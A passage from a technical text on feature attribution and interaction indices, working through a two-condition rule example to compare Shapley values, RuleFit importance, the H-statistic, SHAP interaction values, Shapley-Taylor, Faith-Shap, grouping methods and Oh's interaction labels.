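| High severity, low mobility | +0.60 | +0.30 | 1 |
| High severity, mobility not low | +0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Severity not high, low mobility | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Severity not high, mobility not low | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Severity gets twice as much credit as mobility in the first row, even though the rule requires both, because more background rows fail on severity alone. Spadaccini and colleagues derived an exact formula for the Shapley values of a single rule. If a case meets all of the rule's conditions, each background row that fails the rule contributes one unit of credit, split equally among the conditions it fails. Here, 40% of rows fail only on severity, 10% fail only on mobility, and 40% fail on both. Severity therefore gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and mobility gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

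Rarer conditions get more credit because they fail more often. For two independent conditions that both hold, the gap between the scores is exactly the difference in how common they are, here 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If mobility were low in only 10% of cases, the scores would be 0.44 for severity and 0.54 for mobility, so the ranking would reverse without any change to the rule. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) makes the general point that a Shapley value depends on the distribution of the data as well as on the prediction function.

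The more conditions a rule has, the less credit each feature gets. Suppose a rule has ten independent conditions, each of which holds half the time. For a case that meets all ten, each feature scores about 0.1. These contributions look small, even though failing any one condition would change the output from 1 to 0.

Supporters of Shapley values often cite their mathematical properties. Lundberg and colleagues present them as the only scores with three properties: the scores and the base add up to the output, missing features get no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger impact (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects parts of their argument and proves uniqueness using restricted forms of consistency and symmetry, where symmetry means roughly that interchangeable features get equal scores.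 None of these properties requires the scores to show whether features act jointly.

### RuleFit's equal split

RuleFit, the rule ensemble described earlier, has its own importance scores. For a given case, a rule's effect is the absolute value of its weight times the difference between the rule's value (1 if it applies, 0 if not) and its average. RuleFit divides this effect equally among the features in the rule. A feature's score is the sum of its shares, plus the effect of its linear term if it has one.

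If the running example is a RuleFit model with one rule of weight 1, the rule's average value is 0.1. When both conditions hold, the effect is 0.9, so severity and mobility get 0.45 each. Otherwise, they get 0.05 each. The two conditions always get equal scores, however rare either one is.

Spadaccini and colleagues show that an equal split can be misleading too. They compare two models whose three features follow independent standard normal distributions:

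- F = x₁ + [x₁ < −1] + [x₂ < 3 AND x₃ ≥ 0]
- G = x₁ + [x₃ ≥ 0]

Each bracket is 1 if its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The condition x₂ < 3 is true 99.9% of the time, so x₂ hardly matters in F. But RuleFit, which bases feature importance over the whole dataset on each rule's standard deviation, gives x₂ and x₃ 0.25 each in F. In G, it gives 0.5 to x₃ alone. Shapley values handle this better. For a case that meets both conditions, the joint rule contributes about 0.001 to the score of x₂ and 0.5 to that of x₃. Their dependence on rarity, which seems odd in the running example, is useful here because a condition that almost always holds explains very little.

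RuleFit also adds the importances of terms whose effects partly cancel. In F, the rule x₁ < −1 raises the output where the linear term is lowest, so it weakens the overall effect of x₁. The standard deviation of the two terms together is 0.81, compared with 1 for the linear term alone. RuleFit nevertheless gives x₁ a higher importance in F (1.37) than in G (1).

### Two models with the same scores

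Shapley values have the firmest mathematical basis of these methods, but even they can't show whether a single prediction came from a joint rule. Consider an additive score for the running example:

g(s, m) = −0.35 + 0.75s + 0.6m

Its average is −0.35 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same base as the rule. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its effect in this case minus its average effect. When both conditions hold, severity gets 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 and mobility gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The output is 1. The explanation of this case is therefore identical to the explanation of the rule, but the models behave differently everywhere else:

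| Severity | Mobility | Rule | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1 | 1.00 |
| High | Not low | 0 | 0.40 |
| Not high | Low | 0 | 0.25 |
| Not high | Not low | 0 | −0.35 |

Suppose a province with high severity and low mobility relaxes its travel restrictions, and mobility rises. The additive score falls to 0.4, and the rule's output falls to 0. Subtracting mobility's credit of 0.3 from the original output gives 0.7, which is wrong for both models.

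For any model with yes/no features and any case, we can build an additive model with the same base and the same Shapley values. Each feature's coefficient is its Shapley value divided by the difference between its value in the case and its average value. This gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for severity and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for mobility. We then choose the constant that gives the right base. This works whenever each feature varies in the background data, so the Shapley values of one case cannot prove that the model contains an interaction.

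Scores for many cases contain more information. In the additive model, high severity always gets 0.6, but under the rule it gets 0.6 when mobility is low and 0.2 otherwise. The scores and the base add up to the output, so if every feature's score depended only on that feature's own value, the outputs would be a sum of separate effects. Vertical spread in a plot of a feature's scores against its values can therefore reveal an interaction. Spadaccini and colleagues saw this spread in Dutch health data, where the scores for people of the same age varied strongly with ethnicity. But the spread doesn't directly identify the other features involved, and someone who receives an explanation of a single decision never sees the plot.

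### Measuring what the scores leave out

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the features are independent and average 0, all three Shapley values are 1 in both models when every feature equals 1. But in the second model, increasing x₂ from that point raises the output twice as fast as increasing x₁.

They propose reporting a second quantity, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a feature's contribution depends on the features already known. In the running example, severity contributes 0.4 if we reveal it first and 0.8 if we reveal it second. In the matching additive model, it contributes 0.6 both times. The residual is calculated as follows:

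1. List every step from one set of known features to a larger one. With two features, there are four such steps.
2. Record the feature's contribution at each step that reveals it, and 0 at every other step.
3. Find the closest list of numbers that could be the steps of some single game, meaning that all routes to the same set of features have the same total.
4. Subtract this list from the original. What remains is the residual.

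The residual for severity has four entries, which are each 0.1 or −0.1 under the rule and all 0 in the additive model. Kumar and colleagues prove that the residuals of all features are zero if and only if the contributions are additive, so the residuals distinguish these two models, which Shapley values cannot tell apart.

One of their experiments used a decision tree trained to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. The tree was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.991. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the average predictions were:

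| Known features | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

The light level adds 0.16 if it comes first and subtracts 0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is only −0.04. Light matters here even though its score is near zero.

A feature's contributions can also cancel exactly, giving it a score of 0. Kumar and colleagues describe an invented admissions model with output g + d − 2gd, where gender g and department d are each 1 or −1. The model admits an applicant only if the output is positive, which happens when g and d differ. For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, the output is 0. If g and d are independent and each averages 0, both Shapley values are also 0. Yet the same department would have admitted an applicant of the other gender. The residuals are non-zero, so a reader who checked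 them could at least tell that the scores leave something out.

Calculating residuals exactly requires covering every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. A large residual for severity shows that severity interacts with other features, but identifying them requires residuals for groups of features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether seeing residuals improves people's decisions, and they warn that users may misread residuals as they do Shapley values.

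### Credit for features that cannot change the output

In the second row of the table of Shapley values, severity is high but mobility is not low. Severity scores +0.2, even though the output is 0 and would still be 0 if severity were not high.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard such scores as a basic flaw. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, a minimal set of the case's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. Here the only sufficient reason is "mobility is not low", so severity is irrelevant. They report that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values, relevant features can have values of 0, and irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones. Their analysis assumes that features are yes/no and that every combination of values is equally likely.

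One of their examples works like a small decision tree that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ otherwise. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The tree does not use x₃ in this case, and the only sufficient reason consists of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The Shapley values are −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and +0.125 for x₃. The score for x₃ comes entirely from averages that include cases with x₁ = 0, where x₃ determines the output.

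These scores are misleading if we want to know which features determined the prediction, but they are correct about averages. In the running example, learning that severity is high raises the expected output from 0.1 to 0.5 when mobility is unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva show that Shapley values don't measure relevance, but this makes them inadequate only if the reader needs to know relevance.

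They also compared exact Shapley values with the SHAP software's approximations, using models for which exact calculation was feasible. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order, so a user may face approximation error on top of the problems with the exact scores.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. They ask whether a score can help a user decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

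- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the background data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case.

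The theorem is that no test based only on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the case, some model has both, because one can keep a model unchanged near the case and alter it further away until its average output gives the desired score.

The result requires the feature to be continuous, with some background data outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also requires the set of possible models to be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Many neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

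As stated, the theorem does not cover the running example, because the features take only two values. Nor does it cover ordinary trees and rule sets, whose outputs are constant rather than sloped within each region. But a simple rule can show the same mechanism. Suppose a travel index is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a model outputs 1 if the index is below 50. For a case at 30, the Shapley value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we move the threshold to 90, the score falls to 0.1. Both models output 1 for every index between 20 and 40, so the scores differ only because the models' outputs differ far from the case, between 50 and 90. Each model has only one feature, so the problem can arise without any interaction.

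The theorem is also about the worst case, so the scores might still be useful for models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the case), did much better on some tabular tasks. None of the experiments used trees or rules, so they provide little direct evidence about rule-based models.

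Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. As the office tree shows, a score near zero can instead be the average of two large effects with opposite signs.

They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. This can take a lot of computation for a neural network. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of 10 features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. For a rule with yes/no features, it often takes very little. In the running example, to find out what happens if mobility rises, we evaluate f(1, 0) and get 0.

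### In defence of single-feature scores

Defenders of attribution can reply that these criticisms judge it on a task it was not designed for. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Sivill and Flach (2023) write in *Shapley Sets* that, for the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, equal scores make sense as shares of the change in the prediction but do not reflect how the model responds when x₂ or x₃ changes. On this view, 0.6 and 0.3 are a legitimate way to divide 0.9 between severity and mobility, as long as nobody uses them to predict the effect of changing either feature.

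The reply is sound, but it means the scores have only a narrow use. People often want explanations to decide what to change or to check whether a model reasons sensibly. Even as a description of a single prediction, a division of credit can be confusing. Xu and colleagues describe a model that predicted high demand for rental bikes on one day. SHAP listed winter as a positive factor and the medium temperature as a negative one, which seems backwards. A joint explanation, that the day was dry and relatively warm for winter, was much clearer.

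Another reply is that the value function, which assigns a number to each set of known features, is at fault. SHAP normally uses the average output as this number. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead partly because they count sets of features that should be ignored. One possible remedy is to give a set the value 1 if it is sufficient to determine the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

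With this value function, an irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. When severity is high and mobility is not low, severity gets 0 and mobility gets 1. The scores also no longer depend on how common each condition is. When both conditions hold, severity and mobility get 0.5 each.

The new scores still do not identify a joint rule, because they are the same whether the prediction needs both conditions or only one. If the model uses OR instead of AND and both conditions hold, either one is sufficient. Whichever is revealed first gets all the credit, so severity and mobility again get 0.5 each. The new scores are also harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no measure that respects relevance is likely to have an efficient algorithm, even for some restricted classes of model where exact Shapley values are easy to calculate.

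The most practical defence is that interactions are often weak. Xu and colleagues write that single-feature explanations are reliable only when the model is additive, but a small departure from additivity causes only a small error. For two independent yes/no features, we can work out how small. Suppose both conditions hold, and we use mobility's Shapley value to infer its effect, as in the matching additive model. The inferred effect differs from the true one by

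C × (1 − p)/2

where C is the interaction contrast and p is the share of cases with high severity. The error is never more than half of the contrast. In the running example, C is 1 and p is 0.2, so the error is 0.4: the additive model implies an effect of 0.6, and the true effect is 1. If the contrast were 0.05, the error would be only 0.02, which most users could ignore.

Whether interactions in real data are weak enough for separate scores to be adequate depends on the outcome, even within the same dataset. Spadaccini and colleagues used a Dutch study of 21,570 people to predict blood pressure and cholesterol. Linear regression was about as accurate as their rule-based model for blood pressure, which suggests that a list of separate effects would lose little, but it was too rigid for cholesterol. Their model also found interactions for both outcomes, including one between age and ethnicity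 for blood pressure, so similar overall accuracy does not guarantee that separate scores are adequate for every person.

For a particular person and a particular pair of yes/no features, four evaluations of the model are enough to calculate the contrast.

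## Scores for pairs and larger groups of features

When a model has more than two features, a pair can have a different contrast for each setting of the other features. An interaction index combines these contrasts into one score for the pair, and some indices also score groups of three or more. Indices differ in which settings they average over and in whether they describe one prediction or the whole model.

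### Splitting the variance

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) describes a whole model. It writes the output as a constant plus a term for each feature, a term for each pair and so on, and every term must average 0 over each of its features. For the running example, these terms are the main effects and the interaction calculated earlier. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. In the running example, they are the same variances that explained the permutation scores:

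- Severity: 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04
- Mobility: 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01
- Interaction: 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.04

The interaction accounts for 44% of the total of 0.09.

Main effects account for a smaller share of the variance in longer rules. If a rule has k independent conditions that each hold half the time, its output splits into 2ᵏ − 1 terms of equal variance. With three conditions, the main effects account for 3/7 of the variance, the pairwise interactions for another 3/7 and the three-way interaction for 1/7. With ten conditions, the ten main effects together account for only about 1%.

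### The H-statistic

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced along with RuleFit, applies the same idea to one pair at a time. Let F_j and F_k be the partial dependence functions of two features, and F_jk the partial dependence function of the pair, all shifted to average 0. Then

H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

where both sums run over the rows of the data. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects cannot explain. It is 0 for an additive model and 1 for a balanced XOR. In the running example, it is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44.

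Like the variance shares, H² depends on how common the conditions are. For a rule with two independent conditions that hold with probabilities p and q, it equals

(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For the same rule, H² is 0.90 when both conditions hold in 5% of cases and 0.05 when both hold in 90% of cases.

H² also does not account for the size of the effect. If we add 0.001 times the XOR of two other balanced features to the running example, the new pair gets an H² of 1 and outranks severity and mobility, even though it hardly affects the output. In Oh's benchmark, H² ranked the truly interacting pairs first for the original formulas and for random forests, but on average only 54% of its top-ranked pairs were correct for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. Small accidental interactions in the fitted models may explain these errors, because H² can rank them above the real ones. Three other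 indices, averaged over cases, ranked the right pairs first for every model on which Oh ran them.

Another weakness is that opposite contrasts can cancel. In the majority vote of three features, the contrast of any two is 1 or −1, depending on the third. If the features are balanced, averaging over the third makes the joint effect of each pair exactly additive, so H² is 0 for all three pairs. The interaction appears only in the term for all three features.

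### SHAP interaction values

To score a pair in a single prediction, Lundberg and colleagues apply the contrast to averages. Let v(S) be the average output when we know only the features in the set S. For a province with high severity and low mobility, the pair's effect is

v(both) − v(severity) − v(mobility) + v(neither) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4

SHAP interaction values split this effect equally between two off-diagonal cells of a table, with 0.2 in each. The diagonal cells hold each feature's main effect, which is its ordinary SHAP value minus that 0.2. The main effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for severity and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for mobility.

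| | Severity | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Mobility** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to that feature's SHAP value, and the whole table adds up to 0.9, the difference between the output and the average. The additive score has the same SHAP values as the rule but a different table, with 0.6 and 0.3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

With M features, a pair has one contrast for every set S of other features that we might already know. The value in each of the pair's two cells is half of a weighted average of these contrasts, in which a set S has the weight

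|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!

These weights add up to 1, and each possible size of S gets the same total weight.

### Computing the values for trees

Trees make the averages easy to calculate. To find v(S), we send the case down the tree, following its branch at each split on a known feature. When the feature is unknown, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that took it. The weighted sum of the leaf values is v(S).

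Doing this separately for every S would take 2ᴹ passes through each tree. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, Tree SHAP, handles all the sets in one pass by recording the share of sets of each size that would reach each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces computing time from order TL2ᴹ to order TLD².

To score pairs, the algorithm runs twice for each feature, once treating that feature as known and once as unknown. In the running example, severity's SHAP value is 0.8 when mobility is known and 0.4 when it is unknown. Half the difference is 0.2, the number in the table.

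Computing scores for all pairs takes time of the order of TMLD², so it grows with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that ordinary SHAP values took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Scoring all pairs in that model would take roughly 100 times as long, which suggests at least several seconds per prediction. That is practical for a few cases but slow for a large dataset.

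### Three conditions and three answers

Suppose a rule requires three conditions, f = a × b × c, and we explain a case that meets all of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace unknown features with values that fail their conditions, instead of averaging over background data. So v(S) is 1 if S contains all three features and 0 otherwise. The output changes only when we reveal the last feature, and each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so every Shapley value is 1/3.

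How much should each pair get? Three well-known indices disagree:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

"Order 2" means that the explanation scores single features and pairs, but no larger groups. The three indices obtain their scores as follows:

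- The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's contrasts with the weights given above. The contrast is 0 if the third feature is unknown and 1 if it is known, so the average is 1/2.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives each single feature the change it makes when we reveal it first, which is 0. To score pairs, it puts the features in random order and takes each pair's contrast given the features that come before both members. The third feature comes before both in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3.
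- Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for the scores that best reproduce v(S) when we add up all the features and pairs inside S. The scores must match v(S) exactly when we know every feature or none, and come as close as possible in between.

For this rule, the Faith-Shap scores predict −1/6 for one known feature, 1/6 for two and 1 for three. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict 0, 1/3 and 1. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1, so the total squared error over the six sets of one or two known features is 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. However, Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score, even though meeting a condition of this rule can never lower the output.

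### The axioms behind the disagreement

All three indices satisfy three axioms. Linearity requires that when two models are added, their scores add up too. Symmetry requires that features with identical roles get identical scores. The dummy axiom requires that a feature that never affects the output has no interactions. For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms and efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the output. For pairs, according to both papers, many indices satisfy all four axioms, so each index needs a further requirement.

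The Shapley interaction index adds a recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal the change in one feature's score when the other goes from absent to present. Its single-feature scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change in the output, so adding the pair scores violates efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the length of the rule. With n conditions, each pair scores 1/(n − 1) and the pairs total n/2. For a ten-condition rule, the pair scores total 5, although the output changes by only 1.

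SHAP interaction values restore the total by subtracting the excess from the single-feature scores, which can make these scores negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature adds 1 on its own. They give the main effects as 1 − c/3, which is negative when c is above 3. Their own definition gives 1 − c/6, so the sign changes at 6 instead, but their objection still holds above that value.

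Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, an AND of several features gives no credit to any smaller group whose size is below the order of the explanation, so single features get 0 in the table and the pairs share all the credit.

Tsai and colleagues object that this puts too much weight on the pairs and ignores most of what the model does. In one of their examples, up to 11 people work on a task. One person alone produces nothing, but a group of two or more produces 1 unit per member minus 0.2 units for every pair, because some pairs do not cooperate. All 11 together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, although groups of 2 to 10 people produce something. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.19 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula.

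Faith-Shap seems preferable for predicting what happens when some of the features are missing, because that is the error it minimises. Shapley-Taylor's zeros describe a pure AND more naturally. But at order 2, both can mistake one kind of logic for another. The following scores use the same case and baseline as before:

| Model | Shapley-Taylor: feature | Shapley-Taylor: pair | Faith-Shap: feature | Faith-Shap: pair |
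|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions needed | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any two of the three are enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average, (a + b + c)/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives a majority vote the same scores as a three-condition rule, while Faith-Shap gives it the same scores as a plain average, which show no interaction. At order 3, both indices give the three models different scores, and the three-condition rule gets 1 for the triple and 0 for everything else.

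### Scoring every group

Scoring every group of features could avoid the need to choose an order. Bordt and von Luxburg proposed n-Shapley values in 2023, where n is the size of the largest group scored. When n = 1, these are ordinary Shapley values, and when n equals the number of features, every group gets a score. Oh notes their result that n-Shapley values recover a generalised additive model exactly if the model contains no interactions among more than n features.

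The length of the result makes it difficult to use. For the bike-rental prediction discussed earlier, Xu and colleagues counted 751 non-zero scores among 1,024 groups. They also trained a random forest to predict survival from the records of 1,540 hospitalised COVID-19 patients. For one patient, a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes, n-Shapley took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 scores. Age and hypertension together raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.8 percentage points. Age, hypertension, diabetes and race together lowered it by 9.0. Neither score means much alone, because each is only a correction to the scores of other groups.

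### Reporting a group as one unit

Grouping methods keep the explanation short by dividing the features into separate groups and giving each group a single score. Xu and colleagues' method, iSHAP, does this in three steps:

1. It tests each pair of features for an interaction by calculating contrasts with random sets of the other features known. It draws a link between the two features if a t-test finds that the average contrast differs from 0.
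2. It searches for groups of linked features that minimise (f(x) − Σ v(group))² plus λ for every pair that shares a group. Here v is the average output minus the base, and f(x) is the output, also minus the base.
3. It treats each group as a single feature and calculates the groups' Shapley values.

In the running example, v is 0.4 for severity, 0.1 for mobility and 0.9 for both. Keeping the features separate leaves an error of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, so iSHAP groups them if λ is less than 0.16. For a province where neither condition holds, the error is 0.01. With λ = 0.05, iSHAP would therefore group the two features in the first province and separate them in the second, even though the rule is the same.

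For the COVID-19 patient, ordinary SHAP listed hypertension as raising predicted survival by 7.1 points, the opposite of what doctors would expect. iSHAP put age, hypertension and diabetes in one group worth 28.8 points, 18.6 of them from the interaction. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that hypertension and diabetes lowered predicted survival less for a relatively young patient than for the older patients who made up much of the data.

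Xu and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict new outputs. They mixed the feature values of two cases, added up the matching scores from the two explanations, and compared the total with the model's output for the mixture. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's totals explained about 90% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 60–70% for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley.

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, tests a feature against all the remaining features at once. If the test finds an interaction, the method splits the remaining features in half and tests each half, repeating this until it reaches single features. The number of tests therefore grows roughly as n log n instead of n². For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the method gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃.

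However, the tests can miss rules. In one version, each test compares two randomly drawn cases and can find the interaction in the running example only if the cases differ in both severity and mobility. The chance of that is 0.32 × 0.5 = 16%, so a reliable search needs many repetitions.

*How does this interaction affect me?* presents *Archipelago*, which calculates each pair's contrast twice, once with all other features at their values in the case and once with all of them at a baseline. It averages the squares of the two contrasts, so contrasts of 1 and −1 do not cancel, although they can in iSHAP's test. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group by the change in output when only that group takes its values from the case.

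This score and the contrast measure different things. The paper's example is a text that contains "bad" and "awful". Each word makes the predicted sentiment negative, and the second adds less than the first, so the contrast is positive. But *Archipelago* gives the pair a negative score, as a reader would expect.

All three methods put each feature in only one group. If a model has the rules "s AND m" and "m AND t", the explanation must either merge all three features or separate a pair that interacts. A group score also doesn't show how the features in the group combine. For example, if the baseline meets neither condition, *Archipelago* gives severity and mobility a joint score of 1 whether the model uses AND or OR.

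### Software and the cost of larger groups

The Python library shapiq calculates most of these indices, including Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and k-SII, a version of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the change in the output. It works with any model, and for tree ensembles it includes TreeSHAP-IQ, an exact algorithm that extends Tree SHAP to groups of any size.

TreeSHAP-IQ is much faster than methods that treat the model as a black box. In Oh's tests with eight features, TreeSHAP-IQ scored all pairs for one prediction in 0.01 seconds for boosted trees and 0.26 seconds for a random forest. Exact k-SII took 0.2 and 1.8 seconds, respectively. With 200 features, TreeSHAP-IQ took about 17 seconds.

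For other models, exact scores generally require an evaluation for every set of features, which means 131,072 evaluations for 17 features. Sampling the sets reduces this number. Tsai and colleagues counted how many evaluations it took to estimate the pair scores of a boosted tree model with 17 features to a fixed accuracy. Faith-Shap needed 894, Shapley-Taylor 7,368 and the Shapley interaction index 10,422. Faith-Shap needed fewer partly because they estimated it with a regression that sets small scores to 0, whereas they estimated the other two from random orderings.

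Such a regression assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few groups have scores that matter. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX use the same assumption to search for interactions in large language models, whose inputs can contain too many words to test every group.

The assumption is even safer for a model with short rules. Once we fix a case and a baseline, each rule becomes a product of factors such as a or 1 − b, where a and b are 1 for known features and 0 for unknown ones. A rule with three conditions expands into at most eight terms. A weighted sum of 500 such rules therefore has at most 4,000 non-zero terms, even if the data have thousands of features, and we can read them from the rules without sampling.

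### What a pair score still hides

Suppose we know the exact score of a pair. Can we tell how its two features act together? Take a province with high severity and low mobility, and a model that uses OR instead of AND. The average output is 0.6, and either condition alone raises it to 1, so the pair's score is

1 − 1 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4

Now take the original AND rule and a province where severity is high but mobility is not low:

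0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.1 = −0.4

The scores are the same, but in the first province either condition is enough, and in the second an unmet condition blocks the other.

Oh separates such cases by comparing what a feature does alone with what it does in context. For each feature and each row of background data, the method evaluates the model on four inputs:

- the case itself
- the case with this feature replaced by the row's value
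- the row with this feature replaced by the case's value
- the row itself.

The first output minus the second is the feature's effect in context. The third minus the fourth is its effect alone. The second minus the fourth is the effect of all the other features without it. The interaction effect is the effect in context minus the effect alone. Oh averages these quantities over the rows and assigns the first label that fits:

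1. **Inactive:** both the effect alone and the effect in context are negligible.
2. **Standalone:** the two effects are nearly the same.
3. **Reversed:** the two effects have opposite signs.
4. **Amplified:** the effect is stronger in context, as when both conditions of an AND hold.
5. **Redundant:** the effect is weaker in context, and the other features alone make up for at least half of the loss, as when both conditions of an OR hold.
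6. **Gated:** the effect is weaker in context and the other features do not make up for it, as when another condition of an AND fails.

An effect counts as negligible if it is at most a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. Oh resamples the background rows 300 times to see how stable a label is, and reports the most common label and its frequency.

In the running example and its OR version, the labels work as intended:

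| Model and case | Feature | Alone | In context | Other feature | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, both conditions hold | Severity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Amplified |
| AND, both conditions hold | Mobility | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Amplified |
| AND, mobility not low | Severity | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Gated |
| AND, mobility not low | Mobility | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Amplified |
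| OR, both conditions hold | Severity | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Redundant |
| OR, both conditions hold | Mobility | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Redundant |

The third and fifth rows have the same values for severity's effect alone, its effect in context and the interaction, so only the other feature's effect distinguishes the gated case from the redundant one.

### How well the labels work

Oh first checked whether the method finds the pairs of features that interact. The pair score is an average contrast, with all other features held at their values in the case being explained. The test functions had eight features and known interactions. They included x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, an XOR and a three-way product. Oh applied each index to the functions and to models fitted to noisy samples from them. The table shows the share of top-ranked pairs that truly interacted, averaged over seven functions.

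| Model | Oh's pair score | TreeSHAP-IQ | k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 99.8% | – | 100% |
| Random forest | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Boosted trees | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| Neural network | 86% | – | 95% |

Oh's score was slightly less accurate than k-SII, so there is little reason to use it just to find pairs. It does allow a useful shortcut when there are many features. One can rank features by the average size of their interaction effect, which takes only a few evaluations per feature and background row, and then score pairs among the top 12. With five interacting pairs among up to 200 features, the top 12 always included all ten interacting features, but scoring pairs among them recovered only 61–77% of the interacting pairs.

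Oh next tested whether the methods could identify how a feature acts. The correct label came from the logic of the generating function, and the fitted models were random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

| Information used | Gated cases correct | Redundant cases correct | All cases, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII scores of the feature and the pair | 0% | 0% | 49–50% |
| Oh's four evaluations | 76% | 74% | 86–88% |
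| k-SII, plus the sign of the other features' combined score | 73% | 89% | 88–91% |
| k-SII, plus the sign of the true partner's score | 75% | 99% | 91–94% |

The zeros in the first row occur because the feature and pair scores alone cannot separate the two labels. In the third row, applying Oh's rules to k-SII scores works about as well as using the four evaluations, so the gain comes from the rules. People who already calculate interaction scores could therefore add the labels to them. The method in the last row requires knowing which feature is the partner, and users often don't know this.

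Oh also reports that labels on fitted models agreed with labels on the true functions in 95% of cases. This agreement doesn't show that the labels match the known logic, so the 86–88% is the better guide to accuracy. Agreement fell to 60–70% when the threshold for a negligible interaction was 1% of the output's standard deviation instead of 10%, because small irregularities in the fitted models started to count as interactions.

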